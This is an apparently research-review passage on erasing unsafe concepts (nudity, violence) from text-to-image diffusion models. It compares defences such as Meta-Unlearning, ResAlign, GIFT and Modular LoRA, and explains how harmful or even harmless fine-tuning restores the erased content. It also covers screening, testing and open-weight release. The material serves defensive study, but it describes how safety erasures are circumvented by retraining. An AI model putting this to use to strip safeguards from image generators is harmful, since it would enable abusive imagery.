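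### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations are compatible, and all of them allow harmless data to bring erased content back. Let $g_o$ be the gradient of the ordinary loss at the erased weights. One small step of harmless fine-tuning changes the harmfulness loss by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{harm}}\approx-\eta\,g_o^\top\nabla L_{\text{harm}}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_o^\top\bigl(\nabla^2L_{\text{harm}}\bigr)g_o$$

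The first term depends on overlap, through the angle between the two gradients, and the second depends on curvature. Unfinished optimisation makes $g_o$ longer, which enlarges both terms. If the erased model were at a minimum of the ordinary loss, $g_o$ would be zero and training on ordinary data would change nothing on average. A poisoned sample could still bring the content back from that minimum, because it adds a gradient that points directly towards relearning.

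To separate the explanations, researchers could take one erased model and change its weights by the same distance in several ways. If only one explanation were true, the amount of erased content that returned should follow this pattern:

| Weight change | Overlap | Curvature | Drift back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Almost none | As much as with fine-tuning | Almost none |
| Fine-tuning on dissimilar harmless images | Little | As much as with a random change | Depends on how far the weights move towards the original |
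| Fine-tuning on similar harmless images | Much | As much as with a random change | Depends on how far the weights move towards the original |

The random change is the most informative test of the curvature theory because it meets the assumption behind the proposition. Comparing the two fine-tuning runs would test overlap. Kim, Choi and colleagues' cartoon experiments already give overlap some support, although they didn't equalise the distances. Testing drift would require computing the angle between the fine-tuning change and the direction back to the original weights, which they did not do. The nearest existing evidence is their subtraction test with the Pokémon add-on, in which the add-on seemed to contain part of the erasure in reverse.

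## Erasure methods designed to survive later fine-tuning

An ordinary erasure method looks only at the weights it has reached and ignores where later training might take them. Several newer methods simulate that training during the erasure. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for a few steps and measures how much harmful content it has recovered. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will recover less. Li and colleagues write this aim as

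$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta)+\beta\bigl[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\bigr]$$

The harmfulness loss $L_{\text{harm}}$ rises as the model gets better at predicting the noise in harmful images. $R$ is a retain term, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the recovery counts.

Using percentages in place of the losses shows what the bracket does. Suppose model A shows nudity in 2 percent of test images now and would show it in 30 percent after a simulated run, while model B would go from 5 to 8 percent. A is better under ordinary erasure, which counts only the current rate. With $\beta=0.5$, A scores $2+14=16$ and B scores $5+1.5=6.5$, so B is better under the new objective, which favors lower scores.

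The calculation is expensive because $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depends on $\theta$ through every step of the simulated run. For $T$ steps of gradient descent, the derivative is a product of $T$ matrices:

$$\frac{\partial\theta_{\text{FT}}}{\partial\theta}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl(I-\eta\,\nabla^2L_{\text{FT}}(\theta_t)\bigr)$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the fine-tuning loss. An exact answer requires storing the whole fine-tuning run in memory, and Li and colleagues could fit only three steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a data-centre graphics card. IMMA, Meta-Unlearning and their own method, ResAlign, use approximations that need less memory. Other methods try to provide the same protection without simulating fine-tuning.

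### Separating harmful images from clean ones

Pan and colleagues wanted to exploit catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of an old ability while it learns a new one. They reasoned that if the model places harmful images far from clean ones in its latent space, learning harmful images becomes a new task, which the model should learn badly while losing other abilities. Their training loss is low when the model's predictions for harmful prompts are close together and far from the centre of its predictions for clean prompts. The retain term is ordinary training on clean images.

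One version, noise guidance, changes the training target for harmful images by shifting the average of the noise, for example from 0 to −1. The other, latent transformation, multiplies the model's estimate of the finished harmful image by a matrix and adds an offset. Each takes about an hour on a consumer graphics card.

Both versions of the defence passed the 20-step harmful fine-tuning test when applied to the ESD model with nudity erased. The inappropriate rate fell from 22 to 20 percent with noise guidance and from 26 to 19 percent with latent transformation, while the model without the defence ended at 34 percent. For violence, the rates fell from 26 to 21 percent and from 25 to 19 percent, respectively, compared with a final rate of 33 percent without the defence. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the falls could easily be due to chance, but the gaps of 12 to 15 points between the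 models with and without the defence after training are less likely to be.

In a longer test, Pan and colleagues saw the harmfulness score drop suddenly after about 80 steps of harmful training, and image quality declined too. They call this result counterintuitive and interpret it as catastrophic forgetting. During harmful training, the FID of the model protected with noise guidance worsened by 3.7 points, compared with 0.7 for the ESD model alone. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from damage to the model. That is a good outcome against a deliberate attacker, as long as the model doesn't also break for everyone else.

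They also trained a stronger version for ten times as many steps on more data. It produced nudity in 0.7 percent of images before harmful training and 3.5 percent after 200 harmful steps, probably one image and then five out of 142. Its FID was 30.15, compared with 14.44 for the original model.

Later tests gave less favorable results. Li and colleagues ran the official code on the same ESD model and measured an FID of 47.21 for noise guidance and 31.69 for latent transformation, compared with 16.90 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Pan and colleagues had reported 19.39 for noise guidance on this ESD model. The two groups used different sets of reference images, but that can't explain so large a gap, so their settings must also have differed.

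The method's safety results are worse than its image quality results. After harmless fine-tuning, the noise guidance model had an inappropriate rate of 22.4 percent on one dataset and 24.7 percent on the other, compared with 16.6 and 22.1 percent for the plain ESD model it started from. The defence had made the model more vulnerable to harmless data. Pan and colleagues couldn't have noticed this because they measured image quality but not safety after their own harmless fine-tuning.

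### IMMA, a deliberately bad starting point

Meta-learning normally looks for weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. IMMA, which Zheng and Yeh published in 2024, turns this around and looks for weights from which a particular subject is hard to learn:

$$\max_\theta\;L\bigl(\theta_{\text{FT}};D_h\bigr),\qquad \theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}L(\theta';D_h)\ \text{ starting from }\theta$$

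An inner loop simulates an attacker by lowering the diffusion loss on the harmful images $D_h$. An outer loop changes the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stays high. The method was originally designed to stop people from teaching a model a subject or style without permission, but its objective applies equally well to erased content.

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, *GIFT* found that IMMA resisted later fine-tuning. When an IMMA-protected model was trained on paintings in an artist's style, it produced pure noise, however long the training ran. But IMMA also made the model bad at learning harmless things. A model protected against learning one plush toy struggled to learn a bass guitar. In the nudity test, IMMA blocked explicit images but spoiled harmless ones, while IMMA combined with ESD neither blocked explicit images nor preserved harmless ones. IMMA also needs a separate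 protective run for each fine-tuning method an attacker might use.

Li and colleagues tested only harmless fine-tuning. An IMMA model's inappropriate rate was 7.5 percent after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 13.2 percent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, lower than the rates for every ordinary erasure method in their main comparison.

### Meta-Unlearning, or making relearning destructive

Gao and colleagues add a second aim. If someone trains the erased model on harmful images, it should lose related harmless abilities, such as drawing skin or people. Their extra objective is

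$$L_{\text{meta}}=-L(\theta_{\text{FT}};D_h)-\zeta\,\bigl[L(\theta_{\text{FT}};D_r)-L(\theta;D_r)\bigr]$$

where $D_r$ is a set of harmless images and $\zeta$ weights the self-destruction. Minimising it keeps the loss on harmful images high after the simulated attack and makes the attack raise the loss on harmless ones.

The formula is easier to understand for a single simulated step of size $\tau$. Write $g_h$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the diffusion loss on harmful and harmless images. The step moves the weights by $-\tau g_h$, which lowers the harmful loss by about $\tau\lVert g_h\rVert^2$ and changes the harmless loss by about $-\tau g_h^\top g_r$. Substituting both gives

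$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx-L(\theta;D_h)+\tau\lVert g_h\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_h^\top g_r$$

The first term is gradient ascent on the harmful images. The second shortens the harmful gradient $g_h$, so each harmful training step has less effect. The third pushes $g_h$ and the harmless gradient $g_r$ in opposite directions. If $g_h$ has length 2 and $g_r$ has length 1, a harmful step with $\tau=0.1$ lowers the harmless loss by 0.1 when the cosine between them is 0.5, and raises it by 0.1 when the cosine is −0.5.

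The second and third terms partly compete, since a very small harmful gradient can't do much damage to anything. Also, a model that is still good at drawing harmless things is near a minimum of its harmless loss, where $g_r$ is close to zero, so the third term has almost no gradient to act on. Self-destruction would then have to come from curvature, which this approximation leaves out.

The opposition between the gradients works in both directions, so a step on harmless images should also raise the loss on harmful ones. A meta-unlearned model should therefore withstand harmless fine-tuning well, and it does. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of test images with nudity after 50 or 300 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the number in parentheses is how many points lower this is than without the defence.

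| Base method | One harmful prompt, 50 steps | One harmful prompt, 300 steps | Five harmful prompts, 300 steps | Harmless, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, strength 1 | 4.2 (19.0) | 38.0 (15.5) | 26.1 (8.5) | 4.2 (10.6) |
| ESD-u, strength 3 | 8.5 (14.8) | 26.1 (9.9) | 26.8 (7.0) | 2.8 (3.5) |
| ESD-f, strength 3 | 5.6 (42.3) | 35.9 (23.9) | 33.1 (22.5) | 5.6 (9.2) |
| SDD | 15.5 (27.5) | 35.2 (18.3) | 48.6 (5.6) | 7.8 (10.6) |
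| UCE | 18.3 (9.9) | 43.0 (14.8) | 25.4 (11.3) | 4.2 (22.5) |
| RECE | 5.6 (5.6) | 15.5 (7.0) | 13.4 (9.2) | 5.6 (2.1) |

The defence helps in every condition tested, and the result is more convincing because the harmful test images came from a different generator than the images used to build the defence. But it mostly delays the attack. ESD-u at strength 1 still reached 38.0 percent after 300 harmful steps. The unprotected version passed 38 percent between 100 and 200 steps and ended at 53.5 percent, so the defence makes the attacker train roughly two or three times as long. For ESD-f, the attacker must train more than six times as long. SDD gained almost nothing on the five-prompt set, where the 5.6-point gap is within chance for a test of about 142 images.

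The evidence for self-destruction is weak. Gao and colleagues prompted a protected UCE model for a woman while they trained it on harmful images. After one step the picture contained nothing human, but over the next eleven steps women reappeared, though in poor quality, so further training was already repairing the damage. They also tracked $g_h^\top g_r$ during the defence training and found a downward trend, but the values were very noisy and the run changed only one cross-attention layer.

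Image quality before any attack hardly declined. FID worsened from 16.0 to 17.0 for ESD-u at strength 1 and improved for ESD-f. The main drawback is computing time, which Li and colleagues measured at about twelve hours and *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* gives as about two. In Gao and colleagues' sample pictures from SDXL, the protected models still produced harmless images after 100 steps of fine-tuning on harmful data.

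### ResAlign and its approximation

ResAlign minimises the objective at the start of this section directly. Li and colleagues avoid the long product of matrices by pretending that fine-tuning finds the best weights near the starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}\approx\arg\min_{\theta'}\;L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\mu}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The minimum of this expression, as a function of $\theta$, is the Moreau envelope of the fine-tuning loss. The second term penalizes distance between the new weights and the old ones, and a larger $\mu$ weakens the penalty. The assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, since people usually train briefly and the weights end up close to where they began.

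At the minimum, the pull of the fine-tuning loss balances the pull of the spring. Differentiating that balance with respect to $\theta$ gives the effect of the starting weights on the harmfulness after fine-tuning:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})=(I+\mu H)^{-1}g$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, and $g$ is the gradient of the harmfulness loss there. Only the end point of the simulated run appears, so the program can forget how it got there. It doesn't invert the matrix either. It starts from $x_0=0$ and repeats

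$$x_{k+1}=g-\mu Hx_k$$

five times. With a single weight, $g=1$, $\mu=1$ and $H=0.5$, the successive values are 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.688, which is already near the exact answer of 0.667. With $H=2$ they are 1, −1, 3, −5 and 11, and the exact answer is 0.333. The repetition converges only where the curvature is below $1/\mu$. This may be part of the reason why large values of $\mu$ made training unstable in Li and colleagues' tests.

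Li and colleagues say that IMMA and Meta-Unlearning in effect replace $(I+\mu H)^{-1}$ with $I$, and they attribute part of ResAlign's advantage to its more accurate derivative. When they made the same replacement in ResAlign, the inappropriate rate after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB was 16 percent instead of 7. Greater accuracy may not be the cause of this large improvement. For plain gradient descent, $\mu$ plays roughly the role of the learning rate times the number of steps. That product was at most 0.003 in the simulated runs, but Li and colleagues set $\mu$ to 1. With $H=0.5$, the true derivative of such a run would be about 0.999, which is far closer to the crude value of 1 than to the 0.667 given by $\mu=1$. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the simulations also used Adam, which rescales its steps. Perhaps the larger $\mu$ helps for some other reason, such as weakening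 the gradient in sharply curved directions.

The method also varies the simulated runs. For each one, the program randomly chooses a set of images, a learning rate, a number of steps between 5 and 30, an optimiser, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA. It averages the gradients from several runs before it updates the model. Training against only one simulated attack apparently protects the model from that attack and little else. On DreamBench++, erasure without any simulation ended at 22.7 percent. Adding simulated runs with fixed data and settings lowered that only to 18.3 percent, varying the data lowered it to 3.2 percent, and varying the settings as well lowered it to 1.9 percent.

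### How ResAlign held up

ResAlign's inappropriate rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 0.14 percent before fine-tuning, 1.86 percent after harmless fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and 6.87 percent after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. The recovered share $r$ was 5 percent for DreamBench++ and 19 percent for DiffusionDB, compared with 25 and 82 percent for AdvUnlearn. FID was 18.2, compared with 16.9 for the original model, and the erasure took about an hour. In the second test, which used different prompts and a different classifier, $r$ after DiffusionDB was higher, at 28 percent.

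Li and colleagues used four personalisation methods to teach the protected model a dog, painting styles, Pokémon and faces, and by most measures it learned them nearly as well as the original model. Its nudity rate stayed at or below 0.5 percent. The rate also stayed low during 500 steps of fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, SDXL and two popular community models, which had nudity rates between 3 and 9 percent after harmless fine-tuning with LoRA.

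Some of these low rates come with image defects that FID on ordinary captions doesn't measure. ResAlign erases by gradient ascent, and for a risky prompt the model often draws mosaics, streaks or distorted bodies. It may do the same for innocent prompts that resemble risky ones. Li and colleagues warn that some of the patterns could distress people with a fear of clustered holes. Replacing gradient ascent with ESD's milder training target produces normal pictures, but the rate then starts at 6.1 percent and rises to 8.2 and 11.8 percent on the two datasets.

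When Li and colleagues mixed explicit images into the fine-tuning sets, ResAlign's rate rose with the contamination ratio, as every method's did, but stayed well below the others throughout. They describe the rate under fully harmful training as relatively low. In a roughly equivalent attack test in their appendix, which used only explicit images, the model ended at 24 percent. They call the results of that test largely comparable to those of standard fine-tuning. The 24 percent rate corresponds to an $r$ of 0.66, meaning that about two thirds of the erased nudity came back in an ordinary 200-step run. It is also higher than the rate of a plain ESD model after harmless training.

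That test was one of two in which the attacker knew something about the defence. ResAlign is designed to make the region around the released weights safe, so the attacker added a reward for moving far away from them. The reward made little difference. With harmless data, the rate was about 3 percent on DreamBench++ and 5 percent on DiffusionDB, close to the results without the reward. This is to be expected, because the reward pushes the weights away from the start without favouring the directions that restore nudity, and an attacker with explicit images already has a gradient that favours those directions.

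The second attack moved gradually from harmless pictures to milder and then fully explicit ones, on the idea that related material helps restore the erased concept. The rate rose substantially only in the last stage. Li and colleagues conclude that the defence is hard to bypass without enough harmful data. That is fair, but an attacker who has enough harmful data doesn't need a bypass. Neither attack used training settings optimised against ResAlign, and both were limited to the usual 200 or so steps.

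### Protection without a simulated attack

**GIFT.** *GIFT* alternates between two kinds of training step. One lowers the ordinary loss on safe images. The other changes only the cross-attention layers and uses the loss

$$L_{\text{immunize}}=-L(\theta;D_h)+b\sum_j\lVert z_j-\epsilon_j\rVert^2$$

where $z_j$ is the output of layer $j$ for a harmful image, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise with the same mean and variance, and $b$ is a weight. The first part is gradient ascent again. The second scrambles the network's internal picture of harmful content. The argument for it comes from information theory: a network's output can't contain more information about the input than the layers before it do. Ruining the output alone could leave the information intact one layer earlier, where fine-tuning would find it.

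The GIFT paper also credits the alternation between safe and harmful steps. A Taylor expansion of a safe step followed by a harmful one contains an extra term, the curvature of the harmful loss along the safe gradient, which the paper suggests keeps the two aims from working against each other. But the same term appears whenever a program takes two gradient steps in turn, so it can't distinguish GIFT from simpler alternating schemes.

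On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attacker who trained on Van Gogh's style got nothing usable until about step 600. After that, the model began to copy the training pictures but still couldn't paint a cat in that style when prompted. For nudity, the sample pictures in *GIFT* are still noisy or failed after 2,500 steps of harmful training, far more than in the other studies. Unfortunately, *GIFT* gives no rates to go with the pictures, even though it lists a nudity detector among its measures.

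GIFT doesn't depend on one fine-tuning method, and it also held against LoRA in a test based on sample pictures. Another 1,000 training steps on a harmless scene of a barn and mountains made the protected model better at safe pictures and more resistant to explicit ones. Harmless training weakens nearly every other erasure, so this odd result deserves a follow-up. GIFT protects against one concept at a time and needs a representative set of unsafe images, which would be harder to assemble for violence than for nudity.

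**DiMUM**, by Yuan and colleagues, trains the model to memorise harmless pictures in place of unwanted ones. It pairs the captions of unwanted images with harmless pictures and applies the ordinary diffusion loss to these pairs and to the retain set. Since both losses can converge, the model should settle at a new minimum, and later harmless training should not move it from there. Van Gogh's style returned in at most 17 percent of images during later harmless training when erasure had run for 1,000 steps, and in 2 percent when it had run for 2,000. On the small ten-class generator, 20,000 steps of erasure held the erased class to 3 to 25 percent of images despite a 60,000-step attack.

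This is good evidence, but only about harmless data. DiMUM's objective does not make the erased images hard to learn, so relearning them from poisoned samples might be no harder than teaching the model any other new meaning for a word. Yuan and colleagues' main experiments also did not include nudity.

**Projected Gradient Unlearning.** This method hardens a model that another method has already erased. It collects the inputs $u$ that each layer receives for visually similar subjects, finds their main directions, and forms the projection $P$ onto those directions. During 100 further training steps, it removes the part of each weight gradient $G$ that acts on them:

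$$G\leftarrow G-GP$$

The whole procedure takes about six minutes. If $u$ lies in the protected directions, then $GPu=Gu$, so the hardening steps leave the layer's output for $u$ unchanged. This protects the similar subjects during hardening. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also describes the projection as a guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure. The algebra doesn't establish this, because the person who later fine-tunes the model doesn't apply the projection, and nothing in the released weights forces them to.

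So any benefit has to come from the weights that hardening produces, and experiments have to show it. They do for Van Gogh's style and partly for golf balls, as described earlier, but only with harmless data on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The benefit also depends on how many directions the method protects. Van Gogh's style did not return when those directions covered 50 or 70 percent of the total variance, but it returned late in the run when they covered 30 or 90 percent. Hardening also can't make up for a failed erasure. When UCE had left golf balls in 80 percent of images, the rate later reached 95 percent with or without hardening.

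Tran and Woo add noise to the weights during erasure to lengthen the relearning convergence delay, but with ESD the noise shortened it, as described earlier. Because they measure this delay, their evaluation at least includes harmful retraining, unlike the tests of DiMUM and Projected Gradient Unlearning.

### What the tests left out

The table shows how far the main experiments went. A dash means that they include no such test.

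| Method | Harmful data | Longest run | Other optimisers or fine-tuning methods | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent separation (Pan) | All harmful | 200 steps | – | Named but not tested |
| IMMA | All harmful, in GIFT's tests | 2,500 steps | LoRA and others, each with its own protective run | – |
| Meta-Unlearning | All harmful | 300 steps | – | – |
| ResAlign | 0 to 100 percent | 200 steps harmful, 500 harmless | Three optimisers and several methods, harmless data only | Two simple attacks |
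| GIFT | All harmful | 2,500 steps | LoRA | – |
| DiMUM | – | 60,000 steps, harmless, small generator | – | – |
| Projected Gradient Unlearning | – | 500 harmless images | – | – |

How well erasure survives later fine-tuning can depend heavily on the optimiser. After harmless training on DiffusionDB, ResAlign's inappropriate rate was 1.2 percent with plain gradient descent, 4.8 percent with AdamW and 6.9 percent with Adam. Testing only with gradient descent would have made the defence look nearly perfect. The fine-tuning method matters too. When Li and colleagues trained a version of ResAlign only against full fine-tuning, the rate was 2.8 percent after full fine-tuning but 8.4 percent after LoRA. A version trained only against LoRA had rates of 4.5 percent after LoRA and 9.6 percent after full fine-tuning.

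Almost no one has tested these methods against an attacker who understands how they work. Pan and colleagues describe, but leave for future work, an attacker who would first bring harmful and clean images back together in the latent space and then fine-tune as usual. Each of the other methods also relies on some property that an informed attacker could look for. So far, the published rates cover only fine-tuning with standard settings.

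### Whether full resistance is possible

Li and colleagues think that perfect resistance to harmful data is "inherently difficult-if not impossible" because an attacker can teach the model the erased content as if it were a new subject. Pretrained diffusion models are good at learning new subjects from a few pictures, and developers want to keep this ability. A model could therefore learn nudity again even if erasure had removed every trace of it.

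A defence could do better than perfect removal by making a subject harder to learn than it would be for a model that had never seen it. IMMA and GIFT both attempt this. IMMA's results support the impossibility claim, because models protected with it also lost much of their ability to learn harmless subjects. GIFT's pictures suggest that a more selective block may be possible, and they are the best reason to treat the impossibility claim as a strong suspicion rather than a result. Nudity is hard to block selectively because nudes overlap with ordinary portraits, and GIFT's developers expect more damage to safe images that resemble the blocked content.

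If a defence cannot fully prevent fine-tuning from restoring erased content, it can still make the process slower or harder. How much that helps depends on the attacker. Someone who already has the weights and a folder of explicit images needs only computing time. Liu and Zhang restored an erased object in under seven minutes on one graphics card, so even the sixfold delay that Meta-Unlearning achieved with ESD-f would come to less than an hour. Having to collect thousands of images instead of twenty would be a more serious obstacle, but none of these studies tested whether a defence could require that.

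Delaying relearning helps more when the attacker doesn't control the length of the fine-tuning run. Suppose someone else's 200-step job draws harmful examples 40 times. If relearning is three times slower, those 40 draws have about the same effect as 13 would have had without the delay, and the attacker can't add more. ResAlign's curves on contaminated data are the most relevant evidence available for this case, and they show a clear benefit at every contamination ratio.

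People whose fine-tuning data contains no harmful images benefit most. Li and colleagues think most people who fine-tune are in this group. For them, a rate of 2 to 7 percent instead of 10 to 33 percent means far fewer unwanted nudes in pictures of dogs, friends or cartoon characters.

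## What follows for fine-tuning services and open-weight releases

A fine-tuning service that keeps the weights can screen a customer's images, choose the training method, test the finished model and refuse to run it. A developer who publishes weights can do none of this once someone downloads them. The same erasure method may therefore be adequate for a service but give little protection in an open model.

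A service has this control only while it keeps the weights to itself. Customers who can download the finished model or the LoRA add-on can train it further, combine it with other models or switch off any filter on the outputs.

### Screening the uploads

Screening matters because explicit images undo an erasure faster than harmless ones do, but the detectors make mistakes. Alam and colleagues had three people label 250 images, then compared the majority label with the combined output of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard, a more recent classifier of unsafe images. For nudity, the detectors missed 10 percent of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the safe ones. For violence, they missed 17 percent and wrongly flagged 14 percent.

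Suppose a customer uploads 200 images, 40 of them harmful, and the service deletes every image the detectors flag. At those error rates, the contamination ratio would fall from 20 percent to 2.8 percent if the harmful images showed nudity and to 4.7 percent if they showed violence. These are rough estimates, because the 250 images covered five categories and customers' images may be easier or harder to judge.

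The service can't reject every job that contains a flagged image, since almost every harmless set of 100 would contain one. Rejecting only jobs with more than a certain number of flags wouldn't reliably catch a few nudes. A hundred harmless images would produce 12 flags on average, and replacing five of them with nudes would raise the average only to 16, which is close to normal variation. Someone therefore has to look at the flagged images.

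Even a perfect image filter would not protect the model, because harmless pictures can undo much of an erasure. A filter that checks only pictures also misses triggers in the captions. Someone with harmful plans can teach a model what a particular person looks like using a handful of ordinary photographs, the same kind an honest customer would upload. The danger comes from combining the ability to depict that person with a weakened erasure, and this combination appears only in the finished model.

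### Modular LoRA

Kim, Choi and colleagues propose a training method, Modular LoRA, that protects the erasure without having to detect anything in the data. The service first erases the unwanted content with a LoRA add-on, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$, and leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged. When a customer's job arrives, the service detaches this safety add-on and trains a second add-on, $\Delta W^{\star}_{\text{ft}}$, on the original model. It then reattaches the safety add-on and generates images with

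$$W^{\star}=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W^{\star}_{\text{ft}}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning ends with a sum of the same form, but it trains the customer's add-on while the safety add-on is attached, so the customer's add-on can learn to cancel it.

For example, suppose a weight is originally 1, the safety add-on lowers it by 0.5, and 1.1 would best fit the customer's images. In ordinary fine-tuning, training starts at 0.5 and the customer's add-on learns +0.6, which removes the protection. In Modular LoRA, training starts at 1 and the customer's add-on learns only +0.1. When the service reattaches the safety add-on, the weight drops to 0.6, so most of the protection remains.

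Kim, Choi and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their three sets of harmless cartoons. The table's first four rows give the percentage of images with exposed body parts, and the last two give the percentage of images Q16 flagged when the prompts were about harmful scenes.

| Erasure and fine-tuning | Before | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
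| ESD, ordinary LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| ESD, Modular LoRA | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD, ordinary LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |
| SDD, Modular LoRA | 3.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| ESD for harmful scenes, ordinary LoRA | 41.4 | 60.3 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 66.6 |
| ESD for harmful scenes, Modular LoRA | 41.4 | 42.6 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 48.7 |

With SDD, the nudity rate ended below its starting point. Cartoon training may itself reduce nudity a little, as it did in the original model. For harmful scenes, Modular LoRA preserved most of the erasure, but the erasure had been weak to begin with, so nearly half of the images still counted as harmful.

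Modular LoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA in one comparison on explicit or indirect prompts. After training on Naruto images, the ESD model produced exposed body parts for 13 percent of I2P prompts with Modular LoRA and 11 percent with ordinary LoRA. In every other such comparison, Modular LoRA did as well or better.

Kim, Choi and colleagues measured no loss of likeness from this protection, even though the safety add-on moves the weights away from where the customer's training left them. When they taught the model particular objects, its pictures matched the reference photographs slightly better than those from full fine-tuning.

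These fine-tuning sets were all harmless, but poisoned data should also do less damage under Modular LoRA, because the unerased model already predicts the noise in explicit images well and has little to learn from them. In the one-weight example, training on a nude image would leave the weight near 1, and reattaching the safety add-on would still lower it by 0.5. This reasoning applies to explicit images with accurate captions but not to a backdoor, because the safety add-on may not affect the model's response to the trigger.

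SaLoRA, a defence for language models, works differently from Modular LoRA. It keeps fine-tuning away from weight directions that are important for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA, a Llama model refused 99 percent of harmful requests, up from 82 percent before. But when explicit harmful examples made up 5 percent of the training data, attacks succeeded 84 percent of the time on Llama and 88 percent on Qwen, compared with 94 to 96 percent with ordinary LoRA. A service shouldn't assume that Modular LoRA withstands poisoned data until someone has tested it.

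Modular LoRA also depends on the service to reattach the safety add-on whenever it generates images, including any previews it shows during training. In an open release, users could leave the add-on off.

### Testing the finished model

A fine-tuning service that checks only the usual signs of success, such as image quality, can approve a model that has become less safe. When Alam and colleagues fine-tuned an AdvUnlearn version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on everyday photographs, its FID improved by 57 points and its pictures matched their prompts better, but its robustness score was the second lowest of eleven methods.

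A safety test needs several kinds of prompts, including explicit ones to measure how well the erasure resists someone who wants nudity and harmless ones to measure how often other customers would see it by accident. In Kim, Choi and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning the ESD model on Danbooru images with ordinary LoRA raised the share of prompts that produced exposed body parts from 8 to 50 percent for one set of explicit prompts, from 7 to 19 percent for I2P prompts and from 2 to 8 percent for harmless prompts.

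Adversarial prompts can reveal damage that ordinary ones miss. Alam and colleagues use a scale where 0.5 means no change and lower scores are worse. The fine-tuned ESD model scored 0.68 with their main set of harmful prompts but 0.02 with an adversarial set. Services need separate prompts and a separate score for violence, because a nudity detector does not detect it.

Standard prompts would probably miss a backdoor, but a fine-tuning service holds the training captions, and a trigger has to appear in those captions for the model to learn it. The service can therefore generate several images from each distinct caption and compare them with what the caption describes. It can also insert unusual words from the captions into ordinary prompts, which would catch some triggers that work only in combination with other text.

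The number of images limits what a clean result can prove. If a model produces unsafe images at a rate $p$, the chance that a test of $n$ images contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1 percent of a model's images are unsafe, a test of 300 images has about a 5 percent chance of finding none. A test that finds none therefore can't rule out a rate just under 1 percent, at which a service that generates a million images would produce thousands of unsafe ones. Detector errors can also hide a small real increase, for example when the detector flags 12 percent of safe images. The service should run the same prompts on the model before and after fine-tuning and have people check the flagged images from both runs.

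A service that filters its outputs should also retest the filter after fine-tuning. He et al. observed that Stable Diffusion's safety filter missed more of the images it should have blocked once the model had been fine-tuned. A filter developed on photographs may not work as well on a customer's new drawing style.

### How much an open-weight developer can delay misuse

Once the weights are public, a developer can still affect how long it takes someone to get unwanted content from them. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, set out a condition that a secure model would have to meet:

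$$t_1+t_2\,Q_\alpha\;\ge\;t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time needed to retrain the model, which is zero if the person uses it as released, and $t_2$ is the time needed to make and check one image. $Q_\alpha$ is the number of images needed for at least an $\alpha$ chance that the unwanted content appears at least once. The developer chooses $t_{\max}$, for example 20 years.

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest number of attempts $n$ for which $1-(1-p)^n\ge\alpha$. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a rate of 36 percent requires 7 images and a rate of 1 percent requires 299. At four seconds an image, the first takes about half a minute and the second about 20 minutes. An erasure that reduces the rate from 36 to 1 percent spares ordinary users nearly all accidental exposure, but it barely delays someone willing to keep trying.

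Retraining shortens the search further. Creţu and colleagues report that existing methods usually take less than an hour on a small graphics card. They argue that an open-weight developer should aim to make successful retraining about as much work as training a model from scratch. Ordinary erasure falls far short of this goal. The hardened methods lengthen $t_1$, but the delays measured so far are still far too short.

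### Leaving the content out of training

A developer can also remove unwanted images before training, so the model has less to relearn. Creţu and colleagues tested this approach as a way to prevent models from generating sexual images of children. A model can combine subjects it has learned separately, so deleting illegal images isn't enough. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping all pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content.

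For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in a dataset. The best found 94 percent of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered data and had people judge the results. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but it never took more than 12 prompts to produce it. Filtering also had side effects, such as making playgrounds harder to generate.

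Fine-tuning removed this small obstacle and could reintroduce the concept even when the filtering had been perfect. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children give "no protection to open-weight models".

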